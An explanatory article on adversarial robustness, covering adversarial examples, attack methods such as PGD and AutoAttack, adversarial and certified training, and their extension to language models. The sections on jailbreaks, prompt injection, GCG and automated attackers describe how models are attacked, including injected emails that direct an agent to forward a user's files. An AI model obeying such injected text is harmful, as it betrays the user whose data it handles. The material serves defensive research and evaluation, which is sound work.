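# Adversarial robustness as a training objective and as a by-product of ordinary training

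## Adversarial examples and how resistance to them is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model fail. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the stock example of a panda photograph. An image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories, labels the photograph correctly. Someone then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see, and the classifier gives the altered copy a different label.

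Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when an opponent chooses its inputs within stated limits. Developers can train for it directly, by attacking the model while it learns, or they can train for ordinary performance and hope that better models will also be more robust. Comparing the two approaches requires measuring robustness, and these measurements are unusually easy to misread because each one depends on how hard somebody tried to break the model.

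### Discovery and the linear explanation

Attacks of this kind are older than modern neural networks. Two research groups showed in 2004 that altered emails could get past the linear classifiers in spam filters, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST. Deep networks can be fooled too. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" and a method for finding them, which picks a wrong label and searches for the smallest change to the image that makes the network output it. They used it to make AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, label a series of different pictures "ostrich". The average change over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

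Neither a quirk of one network nor ordinary sensitivity to noise easily explains adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Changes chosen to cause errors reduced accuracy to 0% at about one-sixteenth that size. Szegedy and colleagues also found that examples built against one small network transferred to a second with fewer units, which misclassified 20.3% of them. Larger random noise caused the second network no errors.

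*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain adversarial examples. The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can raise the score by increasing the values with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights. With n input values and weights of average magnitude m, changing every value by the full ε raises the score by ε × m × n.

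A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Software usually rescales these values from 0–255 to 0–1. If the attacker moves each value by 8/255, or about 0.031, and the weights average 0.01 in size, one value moves the score by about 0.0003. All of them together move it by 3,072 × 8/255 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

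Suppose a two-way classifier uses the logistic curve to turn scores into probabilities, and gives an input a score of 0.5, which means 62% confidence in the right answer. If the attacker lowers the score by 0.96, to −0.46, that confidence falls to 39% and the classifier chooses the wrong answer. If the attacker had picked the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out. With weights all of the same size, the score would typically have shifted by about 0.017.

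Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. A deep network has no single list of weights that gives the directions, so the attacker computes a gradient, which measures how fast the model's loss (the error score that training reduces) changes as each input value changes. The fast gradient sign method moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. At ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves handwritten digits readable, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

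The linear explanation is at best an incomplete account of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along the path from an image to its adversarial version than in random directions, which contradicts the explanation's main assumption. The sum above remains correct for linear models, and it still shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a visible one.

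### What the attacker may do, and what to count

No model can resist an attacker who may do anything, and some changes to an input do not count as attacks. If someone replaces a photograph of a panda with one of a bus, "bus" is the correct answer. A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no one could disprove a claim of robustness. The threat model should also specify whether the attacker wants any wrong label or a particular one. A malware author, for example, gains when a detector classifies the malware as harmless, but gains nothing when it classifies a harmless program as malicious.

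For images, the usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. Many researchers measure the change by the largest shift in any single value, the ℓ∞ norm, as in the worked example. Others use the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, the ℓ2 norm. Robustness under one norm and budget does not guarantee robustness under another.

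Real attackers do not have to keep to such budgets. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that used black and white stickers on road signs. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend small budgets as a minimum test, because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, although passing does not guarantee robustness under those conditions.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker has access only to its outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows fully how a defence works, following the cryptographic principle that only the key should need to stay secret. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or adjusts for the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients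 Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a strict rule that the attack comes after the defence is complete and is restricted only by the threat model. Off-the-shelf attacks are a poor substitute because their inventors tuned them against earlier defences.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs after the strongest attack tried within the threat model. Attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked cases, depending on the study, in which the attacker causes the intended failure. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) counts only cases that the model handled correctly before the attack or, for models that write text, harmful requests that the model had refused beforehand. This avoids counting failures that occur without an attack as successful attacks.

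A count of successful attacks is harder to use than a success rate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies. This count shows that the models can fail, but calculating how often attacks succeed also requires the number of attempts.

### PGD, AutoAttack and the upper bound

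Robust accuracy depends on the worst input within the budget, and nobody can check every input, so testers search. The most common search is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge.
4. Repeat many times, often from several starting points.

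Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the runs ended at similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and they also trained networks on PGD attacks. The one-step fast gradient sign method is a much weaker test, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that it underestimates how vulnerable a model is in the worst case.

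PGD can also miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of these failures to its fixed step size and others to the usual loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so the search has no direction to follow even if adversarial examples are close by. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. The network fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

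Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose outputs involve no randomness. In all but one case robust accuracy came out lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it fell by more than ten percentage points. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues held up fairly well. Its clean accuracy was 87.14%, and its robust accuracy went from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. (It therefore got 56% of the attacked images wrong, but by the count that Howe and colleagues use, the attack success rate was 49%, because the network misclassified 13% of the images without any attack.)

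Another defence's accuracy fell from 31.4% to zero. With the same budget for each attack, that model's accuracy was 89.48% under PGD with the usual loss, 35.82% under random search, and zero under PGD with the alternative loss.

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack may miss an adversarial example if its search is poor. A stronger attack can lower the figure, but no later attack can raise it, since a successful attack proves that the model fails on that input. The measured attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

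A mathematical proof can set a lower bound on a model's accuracy under attack. For one MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy and a formal proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true figure lies between the two. Few models have such a proof. Carlini and colleagues observed that verifying even modestly sized networks often takes an impractical amount of computation, and that a proof generally covers only the specific images checked.

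### Worst-case failure and distribution shift

Models also fail without an attacker when deployment data differs from training data, for example because of fog or a new camera. This difference is called distribution shift. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a widely used test for it called ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and motion blur, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity.

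The score on such a test is the average rate at which f(c(x)) = y, where f is the classifier, c is a randomly drawn corruption, and x is a drawn image with correct label y. Adversarial robustness replaces the random corruption with the change, within the budget, that is most damaging to that classifier. A classifier with a high average score can still do very badly in the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

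A network can be robust to common image changes and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work proving this for random noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence which attackers had already bypassed still made a network's predictions substantially steadier under everyday changes to the image. They also noticed that papers had begun to use "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably, which helps to explain why people quote evidence about one for the other. A good score on ImageNet-C, which tests corruptions such as weather and camera effects, is weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

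### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Language models have no natural perturbation budget. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this difference from image classifiers to what counts as a failure. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, so image researchers had to require that the change be small. A language model should never give harmful instructions, whatever the prompt, so the attacker may write anything.

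A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get output that developers have trained the model to withhold. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. In a direct injection, the person using the system types in the text, as when a customer overrides the instructions that a shop gave its chatbot. In an indirect injection, the text is in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, a page that a user asks an assistant to summarise might contain text directing the assistant to send the user's files elsewhere. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but is usually the victim of an indirect injection, and may never see the injected text.

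The same measures apply to these attacks, but with more room for error, because someone has to judge whether each reply is harmful. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A model can also get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so testers need a counterpart to clean accuracy, such as how often the model helps with legitimate requests.

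The search for attacks on language models is also weaker. Gradients are a poor guide because text is discrete, and in 2025 human experts were still finding attacks that automated methods missed. A low attack success rate on a language model should therefore be trusted less than a high robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 defences and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although most had originally been reported with rates near zero. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers' red-teaming, or attacking their own systems to find failures, also regularly misses failures before release.

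## Robustness as a training objective and robustness as a by-product

Robust accuracy and attack success rate describe a finished model, however it was trained. The two routes to robustness differ in the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Robustness is part of the objective when that quantity depends on inputs chosen by an adversary. It is a by-product when a model resists some attacks even though its objective included no such inputs.

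### The standard and min-max objectives

Standard training looks for the model with the lowest expected loss:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An input is x, its correct answer is y, and L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the correct answer. E is the average over pairs (x, y) from the data distribution, which developers approximate in practice by averaging over a training set.

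Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, such as all those within a perturbation budget. The inner maximum finds the change that raises the loss most for a given input under the current parameters. The objective still averages over inputs, so the adversary can alter each input but cannot choose which inputs the model receives.

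If the inner maximum is close to zero for an input, no allowed change to that input can fool the model. In practice, developers use the worst change that an attack such as PGD finds, so the result is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

### One step of adversarial training

A classifier with two input values can illustrate a training step. It multiplies each value by its own weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability of "yes" with the logistic function. Both weights are 1, the input is (1.0, 0.1), and the correct answer is "yes". The attacker may change each value by up to 0.2. Without an attack, the score is 1.1 and the probability of "yes" is about 75%. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or 0.287.

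1. **Inner attack.** Both weights are positive, so the loss rises when either input value falls. With a step size of 0.15, PGD first moves the input to (0.85, −0.05). A second step leads to (0.70, −0.20), which is outside the budget, so PGD pulls the input back to (0.80, −0.10). The score is now 0.7, the confidence 67% and the loss 0.403.
2. **Outer update.** The training procedure treats the attacked input as an ordinary example with the answer "yes". Each weight changes by the learning rate, times the missing confidence (0.332), times the input value. With a learning rate of 1, the first weight rises by 0.332 × 0.80 ≈ 0.27, to 1.27. The second changes by 0.332 × (−0.10) ≈ −0.03, to 0.97.

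Standard training on the original input would have raised both weights, to 1.25 and 1.02. The two methods differ on the second weight because the second input value is only 0.1. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can always reverse its sign, so any weight on it helps the attacker more than the classifier. If training continues on this example, adversarial training pushes the second weight towards zero, while standard training keeps increasing it.

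For simplicity, the example starts PGD at the original input rather than a random point. Mądry and colleagues drew a new random start each time an image came up in training. For CIFAR-10, they ran seven attack steps before each update, with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

The outer update holds the attacked input fixed, although different weights would have led to a different attack. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions because the gradient at the worst input also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, which are not smooth everywhere, and PGD only approximates the worst input. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training.

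Adversarial training can fail to make a network robust if the attack used in training is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step fast gradient sign method and a large budget, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of examples that this attack produces but had no robustness to PGD.

### TRADES and randomised smoothing

The min-max objective never scores the model on an unaltered input. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wanted to control how much clean accuracy a developer gives up for robustness. They split the error under attack into two parts. One is the ordinary error rate. The other, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

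min over f of E[ L(f(X), Y) + (1/λ) × max over X′ within ε of X of L(f(X), f(X′)) ]

The first term is the standard loss of the model f on input X with label Y. The second term measures how far the model's output on the altered copy X′ is from its output on X. The attacker therefore looks for the change that moves the output furthest, whether or not the original output was right. Because the second term doesn't use the label, developers can also compute it on unlabelled images.

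The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term contributes to the loss. When the weight is zero, TRADES is standard training. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

Certified methods replace the search in PGD training and TRADES with a proof that no change within some distance alters the model's answer. Many calculate limits on how much a changed input could alter each layer's output, which is impractical for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided these calculations by treating the network as a black box.

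Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing one, f. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose f gives the leading answer with probability at least p_A, and every other answer with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives the same answer for every altered image within an ℓ2 distance of

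R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. The intuition is that a small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. No larger radius is provable from these probabilities alone.

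The certificate applies to g, not f, and only to changes measured by ℓ2 distance. It guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. Because g estimates the probabilities from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of failing, which more samples can reduce. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, one smoothed classifier had 67% clean accuracy and gave a correct answer with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of images. For scale, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. At a radius of 3.0, the best certified accuracy was 12%.

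### The same objective for language models

For a language model, x is a prompt, y is the response the developer wants, and the attacker usually rewrites the prompt or adds text to it. The inner search is harder than for images because text is discrete. Models read it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that converting text to tokens is not differentiable.

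One option is to search over tokens anyway. Howe and colleagues did this with an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which appends a string of tokens to the prompt. GCG uses gradients to shortlist single-token replacements in that string, then tries them and keeps the best. In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to get 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.

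The other option is to attack the model's activations, the numbers it computes between layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, write the model as a function f that turns the prompt into activations and a function g that turns activations into a response. If α is the attack, ordinary adversarial training minimises the loss L(g(f(α(x))), y), while latent adversarial training minimises L(g(α(f(x))), y). Activations vary continuously, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. The attacker can try to make the desired response less likely or, in the targeted version that Sheshadri and colleagues introduced, make a particular harmful response more likely.

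In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, the attacker may add a change with an ℓ2 length below 6.0 at four places in the network and takes 16 PGD steps to find it, and training lasts for 500 steps. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives less computation as the reason for moving the search from text to activations. For Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues calculated that a method that trained on GCG text attacks used 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training, and that one that attacked embeddings (the numerical form in which tokens enter the network) and activations used nine times as much.

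However, a user typing prompts cannot directly edit a model's activations. Training on this objective therefore uses a stand-in for the attacks the model will face, and researchers have to test separately whether robustness to activation changes brings robustness to those attacks.

Developers can also choose the outer update. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three outer updates for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. A user might ask an agent to summarise some emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's files.

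- In supervised fine-tuning, developers record what the agent does when the injected instruction is absent, and train it to do the same when the instruction is present.
- In preference optimisation, they show the model a response that serves the user and one that obeys the injection, and train it to make the first more likely relative to the second.
- In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

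The reinforcement-learning reward that He and colleagues write down is

r = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task. An agent that summarises the emails and forwards nothing gets 1. One that forwards the files gets 0, and so does one that takes fright and stops. A model facing a jailbreak can simply refuse, but an agent has to ignore the injected text and still use the rest of the email. With rewards in place of losses the two sides of the objective swap over, so the developer maximises what the attacker tries to minimise.

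### Borderline methods

The definition is easy to apply to PGD training but harder to apply to several other common methods. For each of those methods, it matters who or what chose the inputs.

Random noise augmentation trains a model on copies of images with random noise added. The objective averages the loss over these changes instead of taking the worst one, so it involves no adversary. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method that made its altered copies with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, it had 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. TRADES with a weight of 6 had 56.61% accuracy under the same attack.

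*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that a model that makes mistakes under random noise must also have adversarial examples nearby. It found that noise training and adversarial training improved average accuracy on common image corruptions by similar amounts, while *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that adversarial training helped more. These gains are in robustness to distribution shift.

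Some methods fall between random and chosen noise. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) trains a second network to generate the noise that most harms the classifier, while the classifier learns to classify correctly despite it. The second network controls the kind of noise, but the noise in each pixel is still random. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) trains the model to withstand most changes within the budget and tolerates failure on a small share, ρ. As ρ shrinks, the objective approaches the worst case.

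**Large-scale pretraining.** In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. That text may include discussions of jailbreaks, but nobody selected it because it made this model fail, so any robustness that results is a by-product. Howe and colleagues' undefended classifiers are close to a pure case of this, because they are pretrained models fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary examples per task.

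In general refusal training, developers collect harmful requests and train the model to decline them. This differs from adversarial training, even though the imagined user is malicious, because someone who asks plainly for bomb-making instructions has not chosen the wording to get past the model. Sheshadri and colleagues generated harmful requests with one language model and refusals with another, and did not search for requests that the model under training would mishandle. If a developer adds jailbreaks that worked on the model, the training becomes explicitly adversarial.

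*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) trains models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system's instructions come first, then the application developer's, the user's, and finally any text that a tool returns. The model should apply instructions in that order, using each one to narrow the set of acceptable responses and ignoring any that would leave none. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should ignore the user's request because no response satisfies both.

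A developer could teach this rule with ordinary conflicts between instructions. Guo and colleagues instead used an attacker, a language model without safety training that writes lower-priority messages to make the current model break the rule. The attacker proposes a message, sees whether the model fails and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries. The model being trained then practises on the final version, and a short program checks its answers. The attacker's parameters never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on an improving model. The same rule can therefore come from either kind of training, depending on who writes the conflicting messages.

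Letting a model reason for longer at run time before it answers changes neither its parameters nor its training objective. If the extra reasoning makes the model harder to attack, the gain in robustness is a by-product of its ability to reason, unless developers used adversarial prompts to train that reasoning.

Many providers add a second model that filters out harmful inputs and outputs. This filter can make the whole system more robust while the main model stays as fragile as before. The filter is a classifier with its own objective, and its developers may or may not have trained it on attacks. It is therefore best to judge separately for each model whether robustness was a training objective or a by-product.

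| Method | What the objective contains | Does an opponent's choice enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise augmentation | Average loss over random changes | No |
| Learned noise | Loss under noise from a network trained to cause errors | Partly: the opponent chooses the kind of noise |
| Randomised smoothing | Any loss that yields good accuracy under random noise | Not necessarily; the worst case appears in the proof |
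| Large-scale pretraining | Error in predicting collected text | No |
| General refusal training | Loss on harmful requests paired with refusals | No, unless the requests include attacks on the model |
| Ranking instructions by source | Reward for obeying the higher-ranked instruction | Depends on who writes the conflicts; yes for Guo and colleagues |
| Longer reasoning at run time | Nothing new, since no training takes place | No |
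| Separate filter | The filter's own loss | Not for the main model; for the filter, only if it trains on attacks |

### Degrees of explicitness and mixed training

As the table suggests, robustness can be a more or less explicit training objective. In TRADES, a single number sets how explicit it is. For language models, this depends mostly on how freely the attacker can respond to the model. At the low end, developers train on a few handwritten injection templates, as He and colleagues report of the defences StruQ and SecAlign. A more explicit method is to run an automated attacker against the starting model and train on the attacks that succeed, though these may no longer suit the model after training. Guo and colleagues use a frozen attacker that keeps testing the current model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) go further with self-play, in which attacker and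 defender both learn.

In most deployed language models, robustness is partly a training objective and partly a by-product. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on a wide range of capability and safety tasks together with prompt injections from their attacker, GPT-Red, and had trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 resists prompt injections much better than GPT-5.1, whose training included the instruction hierarchy but no attacker of this strength. But the two models are several releases apart, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the attacks from that of other changes.

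Comparisons between model sizes have the same weakness. Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 Instruct models were consistently harder to jailbreak than smaller ones. All of these models had received safety training, and the researchers suspect that larger models learn more from it. The models they tested without safety training showed no consistent trend with size.

An experiment that trains the same model with and without attacks is easier to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B. They tested it against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% before any extra training to 14.3% after plain refusal training, but was only 3.3% when the researchers added attacks on embeddings and activations to the training. Plain refusal training did help against some other attacks. For example, it reduced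 GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding the internal attacks reduced it further to 0.9%. The comparison is imperfect because the version with attacks used nine times as much computation. The automated judge also sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower.

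## Why ordinary training can settle on fragile networks

The standard training objective contains no attacker. Robustness could still come for free if accurate networks were usually robust, or if the training method happened to prefer robust ones. The theoretical case against relying on this has three premises:

1. Many networks fit the same training data, and some of them are robust.
2. Training has an implicit bias, which means that it tends to pick one kind of solution among the many that fit.
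3. This bias leads to fragile networks even where robust ones exist.

Researchers have proved all of this for small networks on artificial data. It is much less certain how far the proofs apply to the networks people use, and a small change to the network can reverse the result.

### One neuron per example

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks with two layers. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input x by its weights w, adds an offset b, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The network then adds up the neurons' outputs, each multiplied by an output weight v:

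N(x) = Σ v_j × max(0, w_j · x + b_j)

The sign of the total gives the class, +1 or −1. Each input has d values and an ℓ2 length of √d, so its values are typically around 1 in size. The training inputs are also nearly orthogonal to one another, as random vectors with many values usually are.

Two points on this sphere are at most 2√d apart, so a change whose size is some fixed multiple of √d can always turn an input of one class into an input of the other. No classifier can be robust to larger changes than that.

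A simple way to build a network that reaches this limit is to give each training example its own neuron. If the examples are exactly orthogonal, neuron j gets the weights 2x_j/d, the offset −1, and the example's correct label, +1 or −1, as its output weight. The neuron computes 2 − 1 = 1 on its own example and 0 − 1 = −1 on every other example, where it therefore outputs zero.

Suppose d is 10,000, so every input has length 100. An attacker must then move an input by at least 50 to switch off the right neuron or switch on a wrong one. Vardi and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for examples that are only roughly orthogonal. If the inner product of every two examples is at most c × d in absolute value, for some c below 1, a network of this kind withstands any change of length up to (1 − c)√d/4.

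### Why a large margin can mean a fragile network

The proofs about training use gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the logistic loss, training continues even after the network classifies every training example correctly, because larger parameters make its outputs more confident and so keep lowering the loss. Scaling all the parameters up together doesn't change how the network classifies any input, so only the direction in which they grow matters.

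Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, had already worked out this direction for a family of networks that includes the two-layer ones. It approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving the following problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i × N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here θ is the list of all the parameters and y_i is the correct label. Gradient flow favours networks that score every example correctly by at least 1 while keeping their parameters small. This is called a large margin in parameter space. For a linear classifier, it is equivalent to a large distance between the data and the decision boundary, which implies robustness. For networks with hidden neurons, a large margin in parameter space can conflict with a large distance to the boundary.

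An example adapted from Vardi and colleagues shows the conflict. Again let d be 10,000, with 10,000 training examples. Each example has the value 100 in one position, different for each example, and zeros elsewhere. Half of the examples are positive and half negative. Compare the robust network with one that has half the weights and no offsets:

| | Robust network | Network with smaller parameters |
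|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron j | 2x_j/d | x_j/d |
| Offset | −1 | 0 |
| Score on training examples | +1 or −1, all correct | +1 or −1, all correct |
| Sum of squared parameters | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Size of change | Withstands anything below 50 | Fails at 2.83 |

The second network has the larger margin in parameter space. To make it misclassify a positive example, the attacker adds 0.04 at each of the 5,000 positions that belong to negative examples. This change has a length of 0.04 × √5,000 ≈ 2.83. Without offsets, the 5,000 negative neurons are exactly at the threshold before the change, so each now outputs 0.0004. Together they subtract 2 from the score, which falls from 1 to −1.

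In the robust network, the same change raises each negative neuron only from −1 to −0.9992, so they all stay inactive. The offsets keep thousands of tiny changes from adding up the way they would in a linear model, but they also make the parameters larger. As d grows, the robust network withstands increasingly large changes, while a change of size 2.83 is still enough to make the other network misclassify.

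The theorem covers every network that meets the margin conditions, whatever its width and starting point. If each class has at least a fixed share of the m training examples, a change of order √(d/m) reverses the network's answer on all of them. When the examples are almost orthogonal, m can be a fixed fraction of d, and a change of constant size is enough. For inputs drawn at random from the sphere, the theorem covers only about √d examples, and the change is of order d^(1/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, when d is 10,000 this is a change of size 10, while another network could withstand a change of size 100.

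The attack direction is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Under the margin conditions, every neuron's weights are a weighted combination of training inputs, so moving an input along this direction affects all the neurons. To attack a positive example, the attacker moves it in the opposite direction. None of the neurons that raise the score can become more active. The neurons that lower the score may start slightly below their threshold, so the first part of the move brings them up to it and the rest lowers the score by at least 2.

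This direction depends only on the training data, so the same change makes every two-layer network that gradient flow might reach misclassify every example, with the sign of the change reversed for the other class. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' observation that adversarial examples transfer between networks.

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on more examples than the theorem allows, up to d^1.5 for values of d from 100 to 1,000. At least 92% of the examples ended up at or near the margin, and a single change much smaller than √d reversed the network's answers on all of those. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

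This setting is still far from that of a photo classifier. The theorem covers robustness only on the training examples, and the experiments used random labels, so the networks had no pattern to learn. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the theorem allows at most about 1,000 examples, compared with 50,000 in the actual training set. Real photographs are also not close to orthogonal.

### Clusters and averaged features

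*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed some of these limits. Its data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres, and all the points in a cluster have the same label. The training set can be much larger than d, and the results apply to new data from the same clusters.

A robust network with one neuron per cluster exists here too, and for nearly all new points it withstands changes up to √d/8. Gradient flow instead reaches networks that classify new points correctly with high probability but fail under a single shared change of order √(d/k), where k is the number of clusters. With 100 clusters, that change is about a tenth of the size the robust network withstands, up to constants.

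The same bias that keeps a network with far more parameters than examples from overfitting also makes it fragile. Good accuracy on new data is therefore not evidence of robustness in this setting.

Here too, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. If the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is as accurate as the trained networks and withstands changes of order √d. Frei and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of directions that affect the output. Near a given cluster, the robust network responds to one direction, while the trained networks respond to all k cluster directions, much as a linear classifier would. The gap in robustness mostly disappears when there are only a few clusters.

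Both theorems describe the limit of endless training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed gradient descent through a finite number of steps on similar data and found that each neuron's weights approach the average of all the cluster centres in its class. A picture classifier that behaved this way would learn one blurred detector for "vehicle" instead of separate detectors for wheels, wings and sails, and an attacker could alter a picture to counter all of those features at once.

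Averaging happens because two-way labels don't require the network to distinguish clusters of the same class. Li and colleagues proved that when the labels name the cluster instead, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities for each class then gives a two-way classifier that withstands changes of order √d, even though it was trained without adversarial examples.

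Finer labels do not guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues constructed a network that classifies the clusters almost perfectly but is still fragile, because each neuron mixes one cluster centre with the sum of all the centres in the same class. Gradient descent avoids this solution, so its implicit bias helps in this case.

Researchers trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with either the usual ten labels or the ten classes merged into two, then scored both versions on the two-class task. The version trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy under PGD attacks. A similar test on odd and even MNIST digits gave the same result.

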